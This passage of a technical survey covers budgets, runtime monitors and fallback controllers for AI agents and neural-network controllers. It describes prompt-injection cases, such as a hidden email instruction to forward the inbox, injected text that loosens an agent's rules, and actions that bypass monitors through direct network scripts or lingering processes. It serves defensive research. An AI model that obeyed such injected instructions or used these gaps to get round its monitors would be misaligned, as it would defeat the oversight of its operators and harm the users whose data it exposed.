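A spending limit in the provider's own system is harder to bypass, because the agent's software can't switch it off. But it usually covers a whole account or organisation, so one runaway agent could use up everyone's allowance, and it doesn't cover spending with other providers. It works best as a backstop for limits on individual agents.

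### The cost of cautious estimates

Khan's standard estimator predicts the number of input tokens from the length of the text and adds a safety margin for some providers. Across 5,190 measured calls, it reserved a mean of 6.2 times the actual cost and a median of 2.5 times. An estimator that adapts to earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1. Counting the tokens with the provider's tokenizer gave estimates within about 10% of the actual cost, but delayed each call by 0.9 to 1.7 seconds.

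With refunds, the reserved money is tied up only while a call is running, so reservations mainly limit how many calls can run at once. If each call reserves $0.36, a $5.00 budget allows 13 at a time, even if each ends up costing only $0.06 and the budget could have paid for 83.

High estimates also leave money unused at the end. Khan added the reservation system to Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, and gave an agent 40 small tasks with a cap of 5 cents. The agent spent 4.04 cents completing 22 tasks, and the system refused the other 18, leaving 19% of the budget unused. With an even smaller budget, the system may refuse every call, which counts as staying within the cap even though the agent does no work.

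Slightly exceeding a budget is often less harmful than leaving a task unfinished. For a single agent making small calls, it may be good enough to count usage after each call and set the cap slightly below the real limit. Reserving budget before each call is more useful when calls are expensive or many agents share a balance.

### Dividing a budget between agents

An agent that passes work to other agents shouldn't be able to create new budget by doing so. Ye and Tan therefore require that the agents working on a task never use more in total than the task's budget:

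Σ *c*ⱼ ≤ *B*

Here *c*ⱼ is what agent *j* uses, *B* is the total budget, and the rule applies to each resource separately. To enforce it, the coordinating agent may not hand out budgets that total more than its own.

Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% for coordination and unexpected costs. From a $5.00 budget, a coordinator could keep $0.50 and give three agents $2.00, $1.50 and $1.00, based on how hard it expects their work to be. If the first agent finishes after spending $1.20, the remaining $0.80 goes into the reserve, which grows to $1.30.

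Even when a total budget is divided correctly among agents, they can exceed it if the system counts spending only after each call, because every agent can go over its share by one call. With calls of up to $0.36, three agents could together exceed their budgets by almost $1.08, far more than the $0.50 in reserve. Ye and Tan report no violations of their rule in 50 research tasks with three agents each, but that result concerns how the system divided the budgets, not how much the agents used. The 50 tasks include the one in which an agent used 56,000 tokens instead of 40,000.

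Zhang's system enforces the total by counting each agent's usage against its own budget and the budget of every agent above it in the chain of delegation. An agent therefore can't get around its budget by starting more agents, just as a process can't get around its control group's limits by starting more processes.

Khan tested how easily agents exceed a shared budget if the software lacks a lock. Three agents each made one call that cost 0.023 cents. The software estimated 0.031 cents per call.

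| Method | Cap | Calls allowed | Units spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate budgets | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate budgets | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, all three agents checked the balance before any of them recorded its spending. A locked counter written in Rust also never exceeded the cap, although Khan tested it with a much cheaper call. Random variation was off again, so the 30 runs show how the error happens but not how often it would occur in practice.

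The safe methods did less work than the budget allowed. Two calls would have used only 46 units, but the locked counter allowed just one because the two estimates totaled 62, which was over the budget. Once that call finished and the system returned the unused part of its reservation, 37 units were available, enough to reserve another call. The refused agents didn't try again, but a queue would have let one of them continue. With separate budgets of 20 units each, no agent could make even one call.

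Khan's own method uses Rust's ownership rules, so code that copies a budget, or uses it again after spending it or giving it away, doesn't compile. A counter protected by a lock enforces the cap just as well, so the only advantage is that programmers can't forget the lock. Most of the frameworks in the catalogue are written in Python, which has no such rules.

A shared balance also doesn't divide money fairly. When four agents in Rig shared 5 cents, they stayed within the cap, but one made 11 calls and another only 2. Separate budgets protect each agent's share from the others but can leave money unused by agents that don't need it. A small guaranteed budget for each agent, plus a shared reserve, would be a reasonable compromise.

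### Do limits make agents worse at their work?

Ye and Tan tested the effect of limits on two agents working on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and the other ran tests and either accepted the code or asked for changes. The agents worked on each problem once with a contract and once without. The contract allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision. Without it, the agents had unlimited tokens and up to six rounds. Under the contract, the agents' prompts also included their remaining budget.

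| | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The agents with a contract used 90% fewer tokens and solved five fewer problems. The difference in problems solved was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of quality. Token use per solved problem fell from about 58,000 to about 6,500.

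The token cap can't have produced this saving. The average and variance reported by Ye and Tan imply that no run with a contract used more than about 30,000 tokens, so none reached the limit of 50,000. The difference must have come from the prompts, the lower limits on rounds and calls, or chance. To measure the effect of a hard token cap, an experiment would have to keep the prompts and the number of rounds the same and set the cap low enough to stop some runs.

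Token use also varied widely across the unlimited runs. The standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, more than twice the average, so a few very long runs probably account for much of the total. Capping those runs could save a lot of money without affecting most tasks. In another experiment by Ye and Tan, an agent without limits kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it, while the agent with a contract completed the same task.

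## Enforcing rules on what a component does

An agent that emails a confidential file to a stranger uses a few hundred tokens, a moment of processor time and almost no memory, so none of the budgets described so far would stop it. To prevent this, platforms place a monitor between the component and whatever carries out its commands. For an agent, the monitor usually intercepts the language model's tool call requests before they run.

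Whether an action is harmful often depends on the task. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool that sends money. An agent needs it when the user asks to refund the person who paid them last week, but the same call is theft when the user only wanted a summary of the inbox. A fixed list of permitted tools would therefore either block the refund or allow the theft.

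### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only observe a program and stop it. The paper treats a run as a sequence of actions and describes the monitor as a security automaton, which has a set of states, one or more starting states, and transitions that give the next state for each permitted action. If the program attempts an action with no transition from the current state, the monitor stops the program before the action happens.

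Schneider's simplest example of a security automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves the automaton from the first state to the second. Only the first state has a transition for sending a message, so the monitor stops any program that tries to send one after reading a file.

Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. If a run *σ* breaks a safety property, some finite beginning of it is already beyond repair:

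*σ* ∉ *Γ* ⇒ there is a step *i* such that *σ*[..*i*] *τ* ∉ *Γ* for every *τ*

Here *Γ* is the set of acceptable runs, *σ*[..*i*] is the run up to step *i*, and *τ* is any continuation. Step *i* is a definite point at which the monitor can act.

Liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, have no point at which a monitor can tell that they have been violated. Suppose an agent must answer every customer. However long it has gone without answering, its next action could be the answer, so there is never a point at which the monitor should stop it. Stopping it would also guarantee that the customer gets no answer. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can block every action except delivery, but it can't make the seller deliver.

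Secrecy is also hard to enforce because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have written if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only the actual run. Monitors therefore enforce stricter rules, such as forbidding a program to send anything after a read, which also block harmless messages.

A monitor that works by stopping the program can enforce a time limit only if it can block the event that breaks the rule. It can enforce a limit of three messages an hour by blocking the fourth message, but it can't enforce a duty to reply within an hour, because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. For the same reason, it can't enforce "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer", even though that is a safety property. Schneider notes that it could enforce the printer limit if the limit were expressed in execution steps, because a stopped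 program takes no further steps.

### Dropping, adding and delaying actions

Stopping the whole program is a drastic response to one forbidden action. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) therefore studies monitors that can change the sequence of actions. A truncation automaton can only stop the program, like Schneider's monitors. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both.

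A monitor can be judged by two requirements. Soundness means that everything that reaches the outside world obeys the rule, and transparency means that the monitor does not change the meaning of runs that already obey it.

The extra powers don't let a monitor enforce more rules if the program may attempt any sequence of actions and the monitor must let each valid action through before it processes the next. Ligatti and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, all four types can enforce exactly the safety properties.

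Edit automata can enforce more rules when they may delay actions. In one example, a customer who takes apples must pay for them, in either order. If the payment comes first, the automaton holds it back until the customer takes the number of apples paid for, then releases both actions together. Ligatti and colleagues showed that, by holding back every action until the sequence so far obeys the rule, an edit automaton can enforce any property of single finite runs that a program can check.

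This result is less useful for agents than it sounds, because an agent can't continue without the contents of a file that the monitor hasn't yet let it read. Delaying actions works better for messages, orders and payments, where the agent may not need an immediate response. A robot arm can't wait for its commands, so its monitor needs a fallback controller with a safe command ready.

Adding actions works well when repeating them does no harm. For example, a monitor could make a backup before every deletion. If the agent had already made one, there would just be two. A monitor can also meet the one-hour reply deadline by sending a standard reply after 59 minutes, but it can't make the agent write a helpful reply.

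### Three messages an hour, and none after a confidential file

A behavioural budget limits how often a component may do something, regardless of the resources each action uses. Suppose an agent may send at most three messages in any 60 minutes, and none after it has read a confidential file. Its monitor needs five states. Four represent the number of messages sent in the past hour, from zero to three, and the fifth, "locked", applies once the agent has read a confidential file.

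| State | Agent sends a message | A message becomes an hour old | Agent reads a confidential file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 sent | 1 sent | – | Locked |
| 1 sent | 2 sent | 0 sent | Locked |
| 2 sent | 3 sent | 1 sent | Locked |
| 3 sent | No transition | 2 sent | Locked |
| Locked | No transition | Locked | Locked |

All other actions leave the state unchanged. The monitor also stores the times of the last three messages to determine when each one becomes an hour old.

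The next table compares three monitors on the same morning, assuming for simplicity that the agent attempts the same actions whatever the monitor does. The first monitor stops the agent at the first violation, the second drops forbidden messages, and the third delays a message if it can send it later.

| Time | Agent's attempt | Stop | Drop | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Send message A | Sent | Sent | Sent |
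| 9:10 | Send message B | Sent | Sent | Sent |
| 9:20 | Send message C | Sent | Sent | Sent |
| 9:30 | Send message D | Agent stopped | Dropped | Sent at 10:00 |
| 10:05 | Send message E | – | Sent | Sent at 10:10 |
| 10:15 | Read salary file | – | Read | Read |
| 10:25 | Send message F | – | Dropped | Dropped |
| 10:30 | Save report | – | Saved | Saved |

All three monitors enforce the rule. Under the first monitor, the agent sends three messages and never writes its report. It finishes the report under the other two, sending four messages under the second and five under the third. Only the lock stops message F, because the hourly limit alone would have allowed it.

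Dropping a message can still cause trouble. If the monitor drops message D, instructing a colleague to ignore message C, the colleague will act on C. The monitor should also notify the agent that it dropped D, or the agent will plan as if D had been sent. Once notified, the agent may keep trying, so it also needs a spending cap.

If messages can be delayed, the designers have to decide whether the rule applies when the agent writes a message or when the message is sent. Suppose the agent reads the salary file at 9:45, while D is still waiting. D can't contain anything from the file, because the agent wrote D before reading it, but sending D at 10:00 would break the rule as stated.

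The rule also has to define the hour. If the count returned to zero on the hour, the agent could send three messages at 9:59 and three more at 10:00. A deferrable server has the same weakness with processor time, and the rolling window avoids it as a sporadic server does. Some rule languages can't express a rolling window directly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, points out that a common logic for rules about past events can't do numerical calculations. Designers then need a richer language or a fixed set of states like the one above.

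### Rules triggered by events

Developers of agent software have built several rule systems on these ideas. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule names a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response. One example rule runs before a bank transfer and requires the user to confirm it if the recipient isn't a family member. Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a prepared action, or ask the language model to reconsider.

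The checks run inside the agent's software before an action, after its result comes back, and when the agent declares the task finished. Only the check before an action can prevent it.

Wang and colleagues first tested rules they had written themselves. They gave 750 risky requests of 25 kinds to an agent that writes and runs programs, and report that the rules caught over 90% of the unsafe cases. In their detailed results, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The reported figure may leave out two kinds of request for which the agent's code didn't contain the requested flaw, since the share without them is 91%. Wang and colleagues reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 run because they judged them harmless.

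In one test, a simulated household robot was given ten kinds of hazardous task. It completed up to 79% of these tasks without rules, depending on the hazard, and none with them. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, rules prevented every traffic violation.

However, Wang and colleagues based their rules on the risk descriptions in the same collections of test cases. The results show that the language can express rules against known hazards, but they are weaker evidence that it can do so for hazards nobody has described.

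Checking the conditions added little delay. It took an average of 2.8 ms for the programming agent, whose tasks took 25.4 seconds, and 1.1 ms for the robot, whose tasks took 9.8 seconds. Asking a person or a language model takes much longer, so the delay depends mainly on the response the rule calls for.

### Permissions written for each task

AgentSpec lets an action through unless a rule catches it, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks every tool call that no rule allows. Progent's rules can also restrict a call's arguments, for example by allowing chat messages only to Alice. Writing these rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes them from the user's request and updates them as the agent learns more.

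In the main example, the user asks the agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The tasks are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes allowing the tools needed for them. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so it gets an error message and then finishes the summary.

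The danger is that hidden instructions could also persuade the model to loosen the rules. After every proposed update, a solver (a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold) therefore checks whether

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

where *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and *A*(*P*′) the set under the proposed ones. If the new rules allow nothing extra, they take effect automatically. Otherwise somebody has to approve them, or the operator can have the system refuse all such changes.

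Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data that tools return. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many useful tasks as before. On ASB, another benchmark, the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

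In the main tests, Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore never blocked anything, so these results don't show how much it contributes. The low attack rate shows that the model usually wrote good rules. On AgentDojo, its initial rules alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. Refusing all expansions led to fewer successful attacks than approving them all, and with careful human review, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so the review wouldn't take much of a user's time.

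The benefit also depends on which model the agent uses. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without rules, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Progent's rules apply to one call at a time, so they can reflect earlier events only after the model has rewritten the rules. Sapien can express such dependencies in its original rules. For the refund, the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only to someone who paid the user last week, and only the amount that person paid. Sapien turns these rules into an automaton much like Schneider's, except that it also stores the results of earlier calls. Sapien refuses forbidden calls and explains why, so the agent can try something else.

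The model that writes the rules receives only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. If the user asks the agent to work through a to-do list, Sapien leaves a gap in the rules and fills it once the agent has fetched the list, so anyone who can edit the list could presumably add permissions.

Agents under Sapien completed nearly as many tasks as unrestricted agents, within a few percent. Tiffany and colleagues report that the rules prevented 93–95% of attacks in AgentDojo and 62–85% in Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. A list of permitted tools prevented about half as many attacks in Toolathlon.

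Sapien's figures come from a much harder test than Progent's, although they look weaker at first. Progent left only 1% of attacks successful on AgentDojo, but Shi and colleagues counted how often particular attacks fooled particular models. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker fully controls the agent, and checked whether Sapien's rules would permit an attack at all. Sapien's figures are therefore the better guide for an operator who doesn't want to depend on the agent's good behaviour.

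Another approach is to track what may have influenced an action. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) does this with a graph of messages, tool calls and results that shows which events could have affected later ones. One of its rules blocks an outgoing email if it depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. This rule would let the agent in the worked example send an email after reading the salary file, as long as no untrusted text had influenced the email.

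This tracking can block harmless actions when a single agent does all the work. Palumbo and colleagues count everything an agent has observed as a possible influence on what it does next. Once an agent has read both a stranger's document and a secret file, the rule blocks all its later emails to outsiders, even those unrelated to the secret. With several agents, the graph shows which ones received the secret. On AgentDojo, the system was about as secure as an existing method that tracks the flow of information, and agents completed substantially more tasks with it.

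*VIGIL* (2026) checks rules about the order of events in a whole run and can identify the call that broke a rule. Agent-C (December 2025) applies its rules while the model is still writing a tool call and makes it go back if the text would break a rule. Agent-C's developers report full compliance on retail and airline tasks, according to a summary in *Harness as an Asset* (2026).

Enforcing rules can help agents do more useful work. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), agents completed more tasks when small checks examined a call's arguments and the current database before each action. Without these checks, an agent could silently make a wrong change that it couldn't repair later.

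### Actions that bypass the monitor

All these results assume that every relevant action passes through the monitor. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the rule has to cover them all. This is especially hard for an agent that can run arbitrary commands. A limit on the email tool doesn't cover a script that contacts a server directly, or one that keeps running after the agent has finished. Blocking network access from the container, except through the monitor, is more reliable than listing every command that could send data.

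How developers install a monitor can affect which tools it checks. Users can add Progent to a finished agent by routing the agent's traffic through a separate program, but this setup doesn't check tools built into the agent. Building Progent into the agent's code covers those tools too. The agent must not be able to change the monitor's code, rules or counters, so these belong outside the agent's container.

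A monitor may also lack the information a rule needs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested monitors on recorded agent runs and found that their value depended as much on what the recordings contained as on the rule language. In the worked example, the lock fails if nobody has labelled the salary file as confidential, or if the agent reads a copy that lost its label.

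### Meanings that the rules don't capture

A monitor enforces the rule as written, which may differ from what its author intended. An agent limited to three messages an hour could send each one to 10,000 people. Designers could limit the number of recipients instead, but the most damaging message may go to only one person.

The lock has a similar gap if it ends with the session. The agent can save a summary of the salary file, and a later session can read that summary and send it. To close this gap, the designers would have to treat everything the agent writes after reading the file as confidential too. Over time, more and more harmless files would end up restricted.

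Some harmful actions break no rules. Shi and colleagues mention attacks that trick an agent into preferring the attacker's product when the user has asked it to choose one. The purchase is a permitted call with permitted arguments. Rules on tool calls also don't cover false or harmful text in the agent's answer to the user. An attacker can persuade the agent to give up on its task, and Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that Sapien doesn't stop this because it involves no forbidden call.

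Vague requests also cause problems because the resulting rules have to be broad. If a user tells an agent to "sort out my finances", the rules may permit a transfer that the user would have refused.

### Models that write or apply the rules

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules. These caught 87% of the risky programs in the test cases and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, the paper reports a figure of 95.56%, which the abstract calls precision and the results section calls the share of risky cases stopped. The paper also reports a recall of 70.96%. Recall normally means the share of risky cases caught, so the two figures can't both be right if the results section's description is correct.

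One faulty rule was supposed to prevent dangerous spills but banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Another protected only the system files named in the examples the model had received. A driving rule for fog and rain limited the car's speed only in the fast lane, and another made the car stop abruptly whenever an obstacle came within five metres. A person who knows the task would probably spot such mistakes quickly, but only if they read the rules before the rules take effect.

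*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. Automatic updates create a further risk, because malicious text in a tool's result could lead the model to loosen the rules. The solver's check detects the loosening, but this helps only if the person or setting that handles approvals refuses the change.

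Some rules need a judgement that ordinary code can't make, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. Sapien can put such a question to a language model, which sees only the values concerned and must answer yes or no. A narrow question leaves less room for error, but the email or document may contain text written to influence the answer. Tiffany and colleagues keep the model that writes their rules away from outside data because they don't assume it could resist such text. A model that judges outside data lacks this protection, so its approval shouldn't be the only safeguard for an action that is hard to undo.

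Operators can limit the damage from these errors by combining monitors. Schneider showed that when several monitors check the same program, an action goes ahead only if all of them permit it. An operator could therefore write the message limit and the lock by hand and run them alongside rules that a model writes for each task. If the model's rules were too loose, the agent might still message the wrong person, but it could send no more than three messages an hour and none after opening the salary file.

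## Switching to a trusted fallback controller

A moving robot can't wait while a monitor blocks its next command, so it needs a fallback controller that can take over at once. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, keeps one ready. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents it as a way to change a control system's software safely while the system runs.

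Simplex pairs a simple, verified fallback controller with an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified. A decision module watches the system and switches to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe.

Switching to a trusted fallback controller suits neural networks because engineers don't have to prove anything about the network itself. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as letting the network have control only while certain safety conditions hold. Engineers call this and related methods runtime assurance, and the aviation standard ASTM F3269 covers them.

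### The last safe moment to switch

The decision module has to know which states the fallback can still rescue. These form the recoverable set, *R*. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set that contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control:

*s* ∈ *R* ⇒ *f*(*s*, *β*(*s*)) ∈ *R*

Here *s* is the current state, *β*(*s*) is the fallback's command, and *f* gives the state one time step later. The decision module must switch to the fallback whenever the AI proposes a command *a* for which *f*(*s*, *a*) is outside *R*.

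Suppose the robot moves at 2 m/s, can accelerate or brake at 1 m/s², and has a fallback that brakes as hard as it can. The braking distance is *v*²/(2*b*), where *v* is the speed and *b* the deceleration, so the robot needs 2 m to stop. Switching at 2 m would still be too late, because the brakes don't act immediately. If the decision module checks ten times a second and the brakes need another 0.1 s to respond, 0.2 s can pass before braking starts. The AI may accelerate during that time, so the robot travels

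2 × 0.2 + ½ × 1 × 0.2² = 0.42 m

and reaches 2.2 m/s. It then needs 2.2²/2 = 2.42 m to stop. The decision module therefore has to switch while the obstacle is at least 2.84 m away.

This calculation assumes the worst command the AI could give, so it does not depend on the actual command. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this approach as shrinking the recoverable set by a margin for one time step. Phan and colleagues list two methods that are more precise. The decision module can simulate the proposed command for one step or, if the outcome is uncertain, compute all the states the system might reach.

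### Giving control back

In the original design, the AI stayed off until a person turned it on again. A robot that has braked for a passer-by should be able to continue. But if it returned control to the AI at exactly 2.84 m, the two controllers might alternate many times a second, so designers set a stricter condition for returning control.

Phan and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the fallback takes over if the AI's next command would leave less than 0.41 m to the nearest obstacle. The AI gets control back only when the distance is at least 0.81 m, which guarantees several steps without another switch.

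The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and controlled the rover for 70,974 steps. Phan and colleagues don't report the total number of steps, but if these runs averaged about 140 steps, as runs in a related test did, the AI had control roughly 95% of the time.

The Neural Simplex design also retrains the network while the fallback is in control. The network keeps proposing commands, and the system simulates them without carrying them out and penalizes the network for each unsafe one. Retraining reduced the number of test runs with an unsafe command from 100 to 8 out of 1,000, and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the improvement might be smaller if they were moved.

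### Checking a plan instead of verifying the fallback

A verified fallback is hard to build for some systems. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, for example, and its safe manoeuvres depend on the other aircraft nearby. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore let the fallback be unverified too and check its plans during operation:

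1. The AI proposes its next command.
2. The fallback works out a plan that starts with this command and then leads to a state that stays safe, such as a standstill.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the module stores it and carries out the first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe or the check isn't finished in time, the module carries out the next command from the last plan it stored.

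The system always has a safe plan in storage, whatever either controller does. This guarantee requires a safe plan at the start, a correct decision module and an accurate model of the system.

In one simulation, Mehmood and colleagues used neural networks as the fallback for groups of three or more F-16s, although the networks were designed to keep two aircraft apart. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, with a minimum allowed distance of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet. In another simulation, 12 robots swapped places across a circle. The decision module rejected ten plans, and all the robots arrived without a collision.

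Checks for seven robots took 1.5 to 2 ms, even when allowing for sensor errors or disturbances, and the robots needed a new command only every 300 ms. The aircraft checks are more demanding. One simulated aircraft ran about 55 times faster than real time on a laptop, so a single processor simulating all 15 in turn could cover only about 7 seconds of flight in the 2 seconds between commands. That is probably too short for aircraft that need almost two minutes to cross the circle. A real system would need faster code or more processors.

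### Replacing single actions

A shield checks each action and replaces only the unsafe ones, leaving the AI in control the rest of the time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) shows how to generate shields automatically from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the AI's environment. The shield doesn't depend on how the AI's network works, but someone has to supply the model, which must show which actions are unsafe in which situations.

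A shield can intervene later and more gently than a switch. Suppose the robot carries out each command for 0.2 s and the shield checks it first. The permitted commands at 2 m/s then depend on the distance to the obstacle:

| Distance to obstacle | What the AI may do |
|---|---|
| 2.84 m or more | Accelerate fully |
| 2.40 m to 2.84 m | Hold its speed, or accelerate less |
| 2.00 m to 2.40 m | Only brake, harder as the distance shrinks |

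Related designs, known as safety filters, choose the safe command closest to the one the AI proposed. This avoids abrupt changes, but *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that such filters evaluate the AI's command by what the fallback could do afterwards. If the AI's plan is to steer around an obstacle and the fallback can only brake in a straight line, the filter may slow the robot even though the plan was safe.

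Shielding during training can also keep a network from learning to avoid unsafe actions. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum, replacing each unsafe action with a safe one and using the safe one as the training example. When tested without the replacement, these controllers produced an unsafe action in all 1,000 runs. Controllers that were instead penalized for unsafe actions produced none. In the 2017 shielding experiments, shields mostly improved learning, so the outcome probably depends on whether the training signal reflects the rejection of the network's own action.

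### A late answer is as dangerous as an unsafe one

A safe command remains safe only for the period that the decision module has checked. Suppose the robot is 2.5 m from an obstacle and the shield allows the planner to hold 2 m/s for 0.2 s. After that, the obstacle is 2.1 m away. If the planner is late and the motors repeat the last command for another 0.2 s, the distance shrinks to 1.7 m, and the robot can no longer stop in time. If the decision module instead treats the missing command as unsafe and brakes immediately, the robot stops with 0.1 m to spare.

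In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built both checks into a controller for a real pendulum that has to stay upright. Every 2 ms, a monitor checks whether the fallback could still recover the pendulum and whether the network has delivered a new answer. If either check fails, the fallback takes over.

Calculating how close the pendulum was to falling took less than 0.4 microseconds, but the slowest trip from the controller to the network and back took 3.976 ms, nearly all of the control loop's 4 ms period. That maximum comes from 10,000 samples, or about 40 seconds of operation if each cycle supplied one. Longer operation could well produce late answers, which is a good reason to have the second check.

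The planner's time budget therefore affects how often the fallback takes over. The network in the earlier example, with a budget at the 99th percentile, overran every 3.3 seconds. If each overrun led to a full stop, the robot would make little progress. If the robot instead braked for the missing frame and then accepted the next answer, it would lose only about 0.03 m/s each time. An attacker who slows down every frame could still stop the robot, though without a collision.

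### Tests on robots, cars and aircraft

Nesti and colleagues also tested a rover in a corridor, where a laser scanner measured the distance to obstacles. The decision module limited the rover's speed near obstacles and stopped the rover when an obstacle was very close. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the module triggered a stop within 100 ms. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the module slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover still reached its goal.

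The trials show that the mechanism works on real hardware, but they cover few situations. Nesti and colleagues made the side zones smaller because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a two-metre-wide corridor. They also left out the one-step prediction for the pendulum to save time. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires this prediction, although no failure occurred without it.

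In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) simulated drives in which the network failed to see a parked obstacle. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without a fallback, and in none with a fallback that detected obstacles by laser and braked. But when the obstacle was in the next lane, the fallback often stopped the car needlessly, and the car finished only 10% of the runs. Letting the decision module use the network's lane detection raised this to 70%. The successful runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds without a fallback.

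Using the network's output inside the safety system is risky. Bansal and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds if lane detection doesn't depend on obstacle detection. However, the same network does both, so a single bad image might affect both. If the network misses an obstacle and also gets the lanes wrong, the car could ignore the obstacle because it appears to be in another lane.

Tests of full-size vehicles have mostly used people in place of the AI. In September 2024, pilots flew a modified F-16 with a system that blends their commands with those of a fallback controller. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), the system passed all 14 planned tests, including some in which pilots tried to break the safety limits. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026), a professional driver tried to steer an electric car out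 of a marked corridor, and a safety filter often reversed the driver's steering near the edge. In a third test, from *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a filter changed the driver's steering by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees) and kept the car on the track. In a simulation of the same stretch without the filter, the car left the track.

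A hostile driver tests the filter hard, and real vehicles have tyre and engine behaviour that a simulation may model inaccurately. But these tests can't show how often the filter would need to correct a neural network, or how much of the time the network would keep control.

### Wrong measurements and unsuitable fallbacks

The 2.84 m figure is correct only if the robot's speed measurement is accurate, its brakes work as expected, and the obstacle stays still. The next table varies these assumptions one at a time.

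| What is different | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.84 m |
| Braking starts after 0.3 s instead of 0.2 s | 3.29 m |
| The true speed is 2.2 m/s, not 2 m/s | 3.34 m |
| A person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s | 5.24 m |
| The floor is slippery, which halves the braking force | 5.26 m |

A designer can allow for all of these, but the robot would then stop for obstacles that pose no danger. Bansal and colleagues assume that obstacles are stationary and sensors work. Their laser method guarantees detection only of obstacles that are tall enough for their distance, which limits the speed at which the guarantee holds.

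Measurement errors are especially serious when the AI and the fallback controller share the same measurements, because one error can affect both. Nesti and colleagues gave their rover's decision module only laser data and reserved the camera for the less critical software.

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a fallback designed for an intact system may fail after physical damage, because the damage changes how the system responds to commands. The safe action also depends on the task. In a simulated insulin pump, Phan and colleagues used a fallback that turns the pump off. Turning it off can't remove insulin the patient has already received, so the decision module has to intervene before an overdose.

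One solution is to have several fallbacks. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several in parallel and selects one that currently works, which takes milliseconds on average. It ran on a rover among pedestrians and on a drone that avoided virtual obstacles. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) also switch a mobile robot between fallbacks and recalculate the safe region to suit the situation. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults and when a network trained by imitation was in control.

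### Reserving time and memory for the fallback

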